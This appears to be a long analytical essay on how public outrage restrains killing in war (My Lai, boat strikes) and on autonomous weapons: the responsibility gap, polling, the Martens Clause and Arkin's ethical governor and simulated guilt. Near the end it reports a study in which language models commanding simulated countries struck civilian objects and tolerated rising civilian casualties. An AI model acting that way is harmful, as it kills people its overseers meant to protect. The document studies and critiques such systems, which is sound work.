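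Devaluation of the victims began before the killing, as soldiers in Charlie Company already regarded Vietnamese villagers as less than human. Calley said afterwards that everyone in the hamlet, including the babies, was or would become the enemy. Officials later tried to discredit the people who had exposed the massacre. Nixon asked aides to look for damaging information about Ridenhour. A congressional subcommittee questioned Thompson so harshly over his threat to fire on American troops that General William Peers, who led the army's inquiry, compared the questioning to an inquisition. Neither attempt worked very well, because both men were obviously decent.

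Army officials also pressed Peers to remove the word "massacre" from a public statement, and he reluctantly agreed to "a tragedy of major proportions" instead. Nixon called My Lai "an isolated incident".

Investigations can calm the public even when nothing comes of them. Congress held closed hearings on My Lai and published only a heavily censored report, and by the time the separate trials ended, public attention had moved on. Investigations can still be used this way. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress were demanding the results of an investigation into a February strike on a girls' school.

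Intimidation worked best on the soldiers themselves. Bernhardt, who had refused to join in the killing, feared that someone in his own company would murder him, and his superiors gave him dangerous duties. Thompson also had to fly hazardous missions. The army gave him a medal with a citation that falsely described a crossfire at My Lai, and only honoured him in 1998 for what he had actually done.

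The framework is a useful checklist, but its five headings are so broad that they cover nearly anything a government does after a killing, short of a full confession. Even an honest inquiry can reduce outrage, and Gray and Martin accept that several of the army's investigations were honest. They also don't measure how much each method reduced public anger. Their account is most convincing on cover-up, which kept My Lai from the American public for twenty months and would probably have kept it secret for good if Ridenhour had taken his friends' advice to leave it alone.

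### Whose deaths turn people against a war

Citizens' sensitivity to their own side's losses is much better established than their sensitivity to foreign deaths. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reviews a large body of research which finds that military casualties consistently reduce Americans' support for war. In Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, support fell as American losses rose. But people will tolerate losses if they believe these secure an important national interest.

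Fewer researchers have studied how Americans respond when U.S. forces kill civilians. Some find that such deaths hardly affect support for a war, but more recent work suggests that many people care a good deal about avoiding them.

These two kinds of sensitivity can conflict. A government that fears losing pilots can order them to fly higher, out of reach of enemy guns, but they will then aim less accurately and may kill more civilians. Drones ease this conflict because they can fly low and wait for a clear view without risking a pilot. Walsh and Schulzke see the danger that drones also make war more attractive by removing the losses that voters notice most. Autonomous weapons would remove infantry losses in the same way. Voters' concern for their own soldiers has never directly protected foreign civilians, but it has given governments a reason to avoid or end wars, and robots would weaken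 that reason.

Armies also face outrage from the victims' neighbours, who don't need a journalist to tell them what happened and seldom doubt who did it. Walsh and Schulzke report that support for the American-led coalition fell in Afghan villages where its forces had harmed civilians. The My Lai massacre also reportedly helped the communists to recruit. An army trying to win over a population, unlike one trying to drive it out, therefore has a selfish reason to spare it, regardless of public opinion at home.

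### Where the chain breaks

On the same morning as the My Lai massacre, soldiers from another company in the same operation fired into the nearby hamlet of My Khe and threw explosives into its shelters. They may have killed as many as 90 people, mostly women and children. Investigators for the Peers inquiry believed that only ten men took part directly. By then two were dead, and the other eight refused to testify or claimed to remember nothing. Peers called it "an almost total coverup". The victims were just as innocent as those at My Lai, but hardly anyone remembers My Khe, which had no witness like Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who reported the killings at My Lai, or Ronald Haeberle, the army photographer who took pictures of them.

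With bombing, the chain tends to break later, at public condemnation. Gray and Martin point out that high-altitude bombing killed far more Vietnamese civilians than massacres on the ground did, without attracting comparable attention. People knew about the bombing and knew whose aircraft were dropping the bombs. They had simply got used to it. After the First World War many had considered the bombing of civilians an atrocity, and the attack on Guernica in Spain in 1937 caused outrage, but the Second World War made such raids seem normal. Outrage therefore restrains a soldier with a rifle more than a bomber crew, even if the crew kills more people. (Whether the public would blame anybody when a machine chose the target is a separate question.)

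A government can also admit a killing and defend it. By December 2025, Americans knew that their forces had attacked a boat a second time and killed people who had survived the first strike. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley had consulted a military lawyer before ordering the second strike. The attack was part of a campaign against boats that the government accused of smuggling drugs, and the campaign continued after the killings became public. In June 2026, *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Associated Press, 2026) described another strike in the eastern Pacific. The fact that six people survived might mean that the military had become more careful about second strikes, but one attack is not enough to tell.

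In August the Pentagon reported that the boat strikes had killed no civilians. Government officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called the report "sickening" and a "joke". The dispute was about whether the dead counted as civilians, since everyone agreed on who had fired. A government that wins such a dispute, or keeps it going, has little to fear from exposure.

Fear of outrage is most likely to restrain an army when insiders are willing to talk, pictures make the victims hard to dismiss, the government is already struggling to justify the war, and the public can agree on whom to blame. Most of these conditions were met when the My Lai story came out, but only one man went to prison, and only for a short time.

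Nearly everyone who exposed the My Lai massacre was a soldier. Thompson complained, five men talked to Ridenhour, Haeberle took the photographs and Meadlo confessed. If autonomous weapons had attacked the hamlet, none of these witnesses would have been there. Vietnamese survivors did report the massacre within weeks, but American officers dismissed their reports as propaganda. Survivors today may have phones and can film a machine's attack, which would make them harder to ignore, but both a witness and a phone would have to survive.

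## Whom the public blames when a machine kills civilians

Most Americans rejected the verdict on Lieutenant Calley after My Lai, but they knew which man was accused of the killings. If an autonomous weapon had killed the villagers, no soldier would have been in Calley's position. An officer would have launched the weapon and a company would have written its software, and perhaps neither would have wanted anyone in the hamlet dead. The public might have blamed the officer, the company or the machine, or its anger might have faded because nobody seemed to deserve it.

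### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is the alleged situation in which a machine does wrong and it would be unfair to blame any person. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons would create one comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anyone else, and nobody has ordered the attack. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly face one for what the aircraft did:

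1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly take the blame when it kills unjustly.
2. It is unfair to blame people for a killing that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The more freely a weapon chooses its targets, the less its programmers and commanders can control or predict what it attacks.
4. The machine cannot take the blame either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
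5. Therefore, once a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly take the blame, and no army may use it.

Sparrow does not apply his argument to the weapons of 2007, which he compares to long-range artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment knows that some shells may go astray, and he is responsible if they do. Sparrow also accepts that negligent programmers deserve blame, and that an army could hold the commanding officer responsible for everything a weapon does. But the army would then sometimes punish officers for things they could not have prevented. He concludes that the weapons his argument does cover are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officers who use them.

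Premise 1 rests on respect for the dead. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who decided on their deaths and why. That is a serious moral claim, but it isn't the only one that matters. If a weapon killed a tenth as many civilians as human soldiers did, a villager might well prefer it even if nobody would answer for the remaining deaths.

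Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers, who can make choices but do not fully understand them, and whose commanders do not really control them. The comparison seems to hurt his case, because when a ten-year-old boy with a rifle kills a family, people blame the adult who armed him. The adult's lack of control does not excuse him, because he did wrong by sending out an armed child he could not control.

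Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, makes a related reply with the case of Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and he shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and on a medical form he had listed killing Iraqis as his only interest. Green was guilty, and the superiors who left him armed were also guilty, though less so. Schieman argues that commanders likewise share responsibility for the weapons they send into battle, and that they will need more foresight as those weapons become more sophisticated.

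Green gave plenty of warning, though, and a weapon that has passed every test may fail without any. Sparrow's argument is strongest for failures that no careful person could have foreseen. The first time a weapon bombs surrendering soldiers, its commander may honestly say that nobody expected it, but a commander who launches the same model the following week no longer has that excuse.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose to close the gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It removes much of the unfairness of blaming him, because he volunteered. But it does little for the victims if he knows that his own government will never hold him accountable.

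### Whom people blame in experiments

Public anger can restrain a commander even when it is unfair, because deterrence depends more on whom people would blame than on who deserves it. An officer who expects to lose his career over anything his weapons do, foreseeable or not, has a strong reason to keep them away from villages.

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) found that people readily blame machines. In one experiment, 145 internet users each read eight short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a sharp metal rod on a production line went through a car worker's shoulder. Half of the accounts involved an "autonomous robot" and half a "machine", but the wording was otherwise the same. People blamed the robots about 0.3 points more on a seven-point scale. An experiment with another 143 people had a similar result. These people credited the robots with more self-control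 and planning than the machines, but with almost no feelings. People blame robots even if Sparrow is right that it makes no sense to blame something that cannot suffer.

This would be worrying if people who blamed the robot blamed its users less. Dawtry and Callan tested this by giving 282 new participants a military story. An officer orders an operator to deploy an armed humanoid robot in a raid on a terrorist's compound. In confused circumstances, the robot fires its machine gun, and a girl later dies of her wounds. Some participants had read that the robot was highly sophisticated, and others that it was a cruder model.

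| Average blame for the girl's death (1 to 7) | Cruder robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

People blamed the sophisticated robot more than the less sophisticated one, but they did not blame the officer any less, and the small drop in blame for the operator could easily be due to chance. They blamed both men far more than either robot.

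In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, in which they varied how much control the human and the machine had. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed its operator when a mistake killed civilians. Greater autonomy hardly changed people's trust in the system's reliability, but it lowered what Zwald and colleagues call interpersonal trust.

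The two results may be compatible. In Dawtry and Callan's story, an officer always sends the robot on a particular raid and an operator always deploys it, so both have taken an action they can be blamed for. Zwald and colleagues compared levels of control from fully human to fully machine, and it is reasonable to blame an operator less when he controls less. Since autonomous weapons remove the operator's part in the attack, Zwald and colleagues' finding that blame falls is probably the better guide to such weapons.

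How well public anger works as a deterrent then depends largely on where the operator's share of the blame goes. Dawtry and Callan cite research on self-driving cars, which found that as the car became more autonomous, people blamed the driver less and others, such as the manufacturer, more. If anger shifted in the same way from operators to generals and weapons companies, the deterrent might even improve, because these people decide how thousands of weapons behave. But the blame could also disappear. Dawtry and Callan call for further experiments that include programmers and the wider chain of command.

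People may also accept different excuses from a soldier and a machine. Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people to judge a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that had to decide whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching would put a child's life at risk, while cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Only 72 percent of participants were comfortable morally judging the AI, and only 51 percent the drone. Those who were comfortable held all three to the same standard, and more than 80 percent said the missile should be launched.

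People still blamed humans and machines differently. Malle and colleagues think this is because people are less likely to see a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify its decision. A pilot can say his superiors approved the strike and he was doing his duty. If people do not accept that defence for a drone, an army may find it harder to excuse what its drones have done.

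None of these answers measures outrage at a real massacre. The participants read a few lines about fictional people, saw no photographs and heard no survivor. The researchers told them what had happened, whereas after a real attack they would also hear a government deny it, blame the enemy or promise an inquiry. They only had to circle a number on a scale, not march, vote differently or stay angry for a month. Before My Lai, most Americans would surely have told a pollster that an officer who murdered 22 villagers belonged in prison, yet when an officer did so, half of Americans wanted the president to free him.

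In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment in May on how much better autonomous weapons would have to be before people accepted them. It includes a donation task with a real incentive, which should show whether people will back their opinions with money, though giving up a few dollars is very different from reacting to news of children killed in an attack.

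### When no soldiers are at risk

Robots would spare a country the military deaths that most reliably turn its voters against a war. Voters may also become less interested in whom the country's weapons kill, since soldiers' deaths bring a war into the news and give families a reason to ask what it is for. A local newspaper with no military funerals to cover has little reason to report on civilians killed abroad.

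This is plausible but not well established. Scholars have also claimed that remote weapons make the public more willing to support killing because they dehumanise the people they are used against. Perry World House's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* notes that nobody had tested this claim empirically.

Sympathy for soldiers can also protect the guilty, as the widespread calls for the president to free Calley suggest. People have some understanding for a frightened nineteen-year-old who shoots the wrong person, but probably less for a machine that was never in danger. Some evidence for this comes from psychology experiments in which people were much more forgiving of human errors than of machine errors. So robotic wars may attract less scrutiny overall, while the public may judge the killings it learns about more harshly. Nobody yet knows which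 effect would be larger.

### Do people oppose the weapons because nobody would be responsible?

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka 2023) describes a June 2022 study in which 999 Americans read a story about a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village with either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Both options pose no risk to his troops but might kill civilians by mistake. Participants said which drone he should use.

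Rosendorf and colleagues asked people to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one, and told some groups how likely each was to mistake civilians for insurgents. Only 7 percent of those not told the risks chose the autonomous drone. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing it doubled, which implies support of about 13 percent. When the remote-controlled drone was somewhat riskier, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies around 60 percent. A much larger safety advantage added little, so a substantial minority still wanted a human pilot even when that made civilian deaths more likely.

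Concerns about responsibility had no similar effect on support for autonomous drones. One group was told that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing. They were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people told only that the risks were equal. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55 percent thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. But people who held these views were not significantly less likely to support the weapon.

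Most people therefore see something like Sparrow's gap when a researcher points it out, but it does not seem to drive their opposition. Participants who explained their choice in their own words rarely mentioned responsibility and worried more that the machine would hit the wrong people. Another 300 Americans, who had to guess the risks, put the chance of a mistaken target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the other.

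*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises the results. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese participants were more supportive of using autonomous weapons overall.

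### Carpenter against Horowitz

If a sentence about accuracy can change so many minds, opposition to autonomous weapons may not be very deep. The American political scientists Charli Carpenter and Michael Horowitz had already argued about this.

In 2013 Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons and let them explain why. She reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that 55 percent were opposed. Some were repelled, and others worried that machines have no morality. Most often, opponents felt that only humans should perform certain acts and that it is "just wrong" to outsource killing.

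Horowitz put a similar question to a new sample and found 48 percent opposed, 38 percent in favour and 15 percent unsure. Support rose among other participants when he told them that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that the weapons offend the public conscience.

In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that he had tested only arguments in the weapons' favour and had not told anybody to imagine that the robots would malfunction, slaughter civilians or make wars more likely. She also argued that conscience is different from opinion. Some people will support torture if a pollster assures them it will stop a bomb, but this shows only that they will set their morals aside for a big enough benefit. In her own survey, most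 supporters of autonomous weapons wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons.

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had not tested how people respond to unfavorable information about the weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people disliked them, and he wanted to know how firm that dislike was. He added that few people have thought much about the subject, so their answer to a question asked without context may not be a settled view. Someone who hates all weapons will say that he opposes autonomous ones too.

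Carpenter is right that an experiment that presents only favourable arguments cannot show where opinion would settle after a fair debate. But Horowitz's question is more relevant to whether the public would restrain a government, because any government that introduces these weapons will tell voters that they save soldiers' lives, and probably also that the enemy has them. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup found that Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48 to 39 percent, but that opinion changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already working on them.

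Ten years later, Horowitz has moved some way towards Carpenter. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two national surveys to separate people who object to the weapons as such from people who object to what they expect the weapons to do. Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction is common, but that some people's views depend on results, especially on whether the weapons would protect civilians. Protecting civilians is a better reason to change one's mind than national advantage, and the finding fits what Rosendorf and colleagues found about accuracy.

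Even a very large majority can therefore be hard to interpret. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports a poll of 1,976 Americans in which 79 percent said that a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. But 75 percent also said that AI was not yet reliable enough, so some of those who want a human to decide may not hold that view as a principle and may drop it once they think AI is reliable enough.

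Opposition also does not extend to military AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They rated the autonomous system least appropriate in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

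People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less supportive of that system, but believing that AI is good for society predicted support about four times as strongly. Jungherr and colleagues asked about a defensive weapon and did not mention civilians, so an offensive one would probably have received less support.

### Polls and the Martens Clause

These arguments about polling matter in law because of the Martens Clause. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers wanted a treaty on the rights of occupying armies, and smaller states feared that it would give their people too little protection. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens settled the dispute with a clause for cases that the treaty did not cover. Under the modern version, from 1977, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by treaty are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and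 public conscience.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause adds to the law of war. On the narrowest reading, it only restates that an act is not automatically lawful because no treaty forbids it. Others read its references to humanity and public conscience as legal standards in their own right, so a weapon that offends either is unlawful. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that courts should use them to interpret other rules whose meaning is in doubt. Polls could help to outlaw a weapon on the broadest reading, but would count for very little on the narrowest.

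Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons fail both tests, citing opinion polls as part of the evidence. The campaign it helped to found has since commissioned more polls. In Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 62 percent of respondents in 28 countries opposed the use of such weapons and 21 percent supported it.

An average across countries can hide differences between them. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an earlier poll with almost the same overall result, found Indians in favour by 50 to 37 percent and Israelis evenly split at 41 percent each. If there is a public conscience, it is unclear whether India's public doesn't recognise what it demands or disagrees with it.

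Opponents of a ban object that public opinion is too fickle, divided and easy to manipulate to serve as a legal standard, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Human Rights Watch partly avoids this objection by giving more weight to open letters from scientists, religious leaders and other experts, who have thought about the matter for longer. But people who sign open letters against a weapon are self-selected, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

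Human Rights Watch also treats humanity and public conscience as supporting the same conclusion, but they might not always do so. If autonomous weapons turned out to kill far fewer civilians than soldiers do, some people who now oppose them would change their minds for moral reasons. A government could then cite the Martens Clause to defend the weapons.

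## Coding the laws of war and simulated guilt into a weapon

Many people's opposition to autonomous weapons seems to depend on how many civilians they expect the weapons to kill. Engineers can try to lower that number by programming restraint into the weapons. Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, published the fullest design of this kind between 2008 and 2012. Its ethical governor blocks attacks that break coded rules. Its ethical adaptor takes weapons away from a robot that has done more harm than it predicted, and its responsibility advisor requires named people to accept responsibility before a mission starts. Arkin's laboratory built prototypes of all three but ran them only in simulation.

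### How the governor decides

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner compare it to James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The rest of the software can be as aggressive as its designers like, because no lethal action reaches the weapons without passing the governor.

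| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | A response that the robot's control software proposes |
| P | The set of all possible responses |
| ρᵢⱼ | Lethal response j in situation i, such as firing a missile at a convoy |
| P-ethical, P-unethical | The lethal responses that the rules allow, and those they do not |
| ø | The null response, meaning no lethal action |
| C-forbidden, C-obligate | The coded prohibitions, and the coded obligations to fire |

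The design requires that the robot never carry out an unethical response. If a proposed response is ethical, the governor lets it through. Otherwise, the governor replaces it with no action or with another response that the rules allow.

These symbols express the goal but do not explain how to tell an ethical response from an unethical one. The software does this through a series of tests, provided that commanders have authorised lethal force and somebody has accepted responsibility for it.

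1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it has not, it can try to get a better look.
2. The attack must not break any prohibition. These come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, an army's own orders about when its forces may fire.
3. At least one obligation in the rules of engagement must require the attack.
4. The expected harm to civilians must stay below a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target. The software searches through weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for an acceptable combination.
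5. If the attack fails any test, the robot does not fire. When a prohibition blocks the attack, the governor tells the planning software and the operator which rule was responsible.

The third test is unusual because the laws of war never require anyone to shoot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist on it because it makes responsibility easier to trace, since somebody must have written the order that required the attack. The test also partly addresses Shany and Shereshevsky's fear of a machine that always uses as much force as the law allows, because this machine would use only as much as its orders require.

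But the governor leaves no room for mercy. Its rules either forbid the robot to shoot an enemy or require it to, whereas Orwell could spare the man holding up his trousers because he was free to shoot or not.

### A funeral in the kill zone

One of the demonstrations recreates an event from 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone flies along a set path with orders to attack enemy soldiers, tanks and small convoys, but only inside marked "kill zones". It finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside one of these zones, and its control software proposes to attack them.

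The governor turns the sensor and map data into simple statements that the target is identified, inside the kill zone, and close to a cultural landmark, the cemetery. It then checks the prohibitions, one of which applies whenever "TargetDiscriminated" and "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" are both true. Since both are true here, the governor suppresses the attack, and the commander receives the reason.

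Human commanders made the same decision in 2006, so the governor does only as well as they did. The coded rule also differs from the written law, which prohibits attacks on cultural property. The code prohibits attacks on anyone near such property, so somebody has to set the distance. Because the rule protects the cemetery rather than the mourners, it would not have stopped the attack if the same men had buried their friend in an unmarked field. The limit on civilian harm might have stopped it if the robot had detected their families.

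In another demonstration, the drone finds an enemy convoy, which its rules require it to attack. A hospital stands to the west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor rejects every release position from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments, and chooses one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi.

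A human commander might lawfully make the same choice. But the prototype starts with the most effective weapon and tries a smaller one only if it finds no acceptable release position for the first. In the simulation's hypothetical figures, the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and a Hellfire missile only those within 20 feet. The missile might have spared the taxi, though it was much less likely to destroy the convoy (20 percent, against 90 for the bomb). The software never tried it, because the bomb already met the limit. Arkin and colleagues endorse Walzer's principle that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, but their code stops trying to reduce them once the expected number is low enough.

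### Simulated guilt

The ethical adaptor deals with attacks that the governor allows and that then go wrong. It borrows a model from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who estimate how likely a person is to feel guilty:

ln[Pᵢⱼ / (1 − Pᵢⱼ)] = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i feels guilty in situation j, βⱼ is how strongly the situation provokes guilt, θᵢ is the person's threshold for feeling it, and aⱼ is a weight for the situation. When βⱼ equals θᵢ, the person has an even chance of feeling guilty.

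A robot needs an amount of guilt instead of a probability, so Arkin and colleagues use the right-hand side directly:

Guiltᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

The value of βⱼ is the sum of four kinds of harm, each multiplied by a weight, σ, plus a term, τ, for input from the operator. The weight aⱼ falls as the mission becomes more important, from 1 for low importance to 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

After each attack, the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. Its simulated guilt increases if the observed damage exceeds the prediction by more than a tolerance that the designers set for that kind of damage. Criticism from people can also increase the guilt.

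In the main demonstration, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium importance drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground troops then report two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged building.

| Kind of harm | Amount | Weight | Guilt added (× 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
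| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 1 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allows | 1 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

(The 1s in the last two kinds of harm stand for the size of the misjudgement, not for one person or one building. The calculation leaves out θ and τ, which amounts to setting both to zero.)

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. A level of 57.75 is above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with a Hellfire missile and again kills more civilians than it predicted. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon until somebody reviews the mission or an operator overrides the decision. The helicopter can still fly reconnaissance. Its guilt can only rise during a mission unless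 an operator intervenes.

The demonstration shows that the software acts according to its calculations, but not that fewer civilians would die. Arkin and colleagues say they chose the numbers arbitrarily as a proof of concept, but some of the problems would remain with better numbers.

The adaptor mostly measures unexpected harm. Of the 57.75 points, 1.5 come from the two deaths themselves, and nearly all the rest come from harm that exceeded the allowance. If a robot had permission to kill 20 civilians and correctly predicted that it would, its guilt score would not rise unless a person criticised it, though a soldier might never forgive himself for the same attack.

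The adaptor also depends on somebody finding the bodies. Without the ground troops, the robot might have counted only the building and added 18.75 points instead of 57.75. Whoever rates the importance of missions and targets can also loosen both safeguards, because a higher rating raises the number of civilian deaths permitted in an attack and reduces the guilt added afterward.

### Signing for the mission

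The responsibility advisor takes the operator through a series of screens. He enters his name, military ID number and the date of his latest training, and the software checks that he is authorised. He picks a mission that his commander has approved. Then he reads and accepts each obligation to fire, one at a time, along with news reports about similar incidents, and any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally he types his name to accept responsibility.

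He can also override the governor in either direction.

| Governor | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire, against the governor's advice |
| Fire | No | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack immediately, but forcing an attack that the system has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, each with a separate code. The operator must first read and tick off the reason each rule forbids the attack. The system then logs the override and sends a message to military lawyers and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues hope these steps will make people think carefully, but add that it may be wise to leave out the power to force an attack, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

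That would be the better design. As published, a single override signal reverses whatever the governor outputs. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an attack on a convoy, and the convoy then drives up to a hospital. The governor's output changes to "do not fire", and if the override is still on, it reverses that too. The operator's command to stop now permits the attack, unless the software cancels the override or demands the second code. An engineer could easily fix this, but it shows how a safeguard can fail for reasons unrelated to ethics.

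Arkin and colleagues believe the advisor makes Sparrow's responsibility gap solvable, because people explicitly accept responsibility at each stage. They are right about overrides, since the log would record who forced the attack. Their argument is less convincing for a failure that nobody foresaw. Typing his name gives the operator no more control over the weapon, so he is in much the same position as the person with "blank check" responsibility in Champagne and Tonkens' proposal. The laboratory's feasibility test also did not show that the advisor changes soldiers' behaviour, because the user was an experimenter pretending to be a novice.

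### Facts the sensors may not supply

"TargetDiscriminated" in the code stands for one of the hardest judgements in war. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. The difference lies partly in his intent, which a camera can't record. The governor takes that judgement as an input and uses it to select a response.

Arkin and colleagues openly assume that robots will be able to make such distinctions, but concede that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. Arkin listed it among the "daunting problems" that remained, along with turning treaties into a form machines can use. In reply, he again relies on the better sensors he expects and on robots' ability to hold their fire when unsure.

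Holding fire when in doubt helps, but someone still has to decide how certain the robot must be before it fires. If the threshold is 90 percent and the robot's estimates are accurate, up to one in ten of the people it fires at will be wrong targets. A threshold of 99 percent would spare most of them but might leave the robot unable to fight.

One case that Arkin and colleagues recreate is based on video footage from an American Apache helicopter. The crew fire on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. Somebody then instructs the pilot to kill the wounded man. The governor's rule is that once an identified enemy is wounded or surrenders, the robot must hold its fire and ask friendly troops to take him prisoner. A robot that followed this rule would have done better than the crew, but it would have to distinguish a wounded man lying still from an unhurt one taking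 cover.

*Warfare* reports continuing disagreement about whether machines can ever satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality. Better machine vision may eventually help with distinction, at least when enemies wear uniforms or drive tanks.

### Proportionality as a number

Better cameras will help less with proportionality. The prototype rated the importance of targets from 1 to 5. Level 1 justified no harm to civilians, level 2 low harm, levels 3 and 4 medium harm, and level 5 high harm. These values were only examples, but any such scale weighs military advantage against human lives, and neither the law nor sensor data specifies how much harm a given advantage justifies.

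The importance of a target can change within hours. A bridge that enemy tanks are about to cross in the morning may have almost no military value by the afternoon if the tanks have gone another way. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that a system's results need to be weighed against the current situation, which will usually involve some human control. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, which describes a program that scores the "relative evil" of two military options, identifies a trade-off between simplifying the program's inputs and trusting its outputs.

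Arkin's use of numbers has a parallel in military doctrine, which has a "non-combatant casualty value". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts this value to measure how much civilian harm AI systems tolerate. A written limit has an advantage over a commander's instinct because lawyers can read it and argue about it before anyone dies.

A language model might take more of the situation into account than Arkin's grid can. But when Drinkall had three of them (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) command countries in 90 simulated crises, all three broke the laws of war by striking civilian objects, in 17 to 67 percent of simulations depending on the model. The average casualty value of their attacks also rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. Newer models have since replaced these three, which Drinkall tested off the shelf, without a governor to block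 their choices. The results are still a good argument for a governor, because a fixed limit does not loosen as a crisis goes on.

### A counter instead of a conscience

In a footnote, Arkin and colleagues explain that "guilt" means only the value of a variable that can change the robot's behaviour. Arkin does not claim that the robot feels anything. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) objects more generally to reading morality into such mechanisms. It argues that a machine's inability to carry out a prohibited action does not show that it recognises the prohibition, and that giving a machine a negative score is not like punishing a person.

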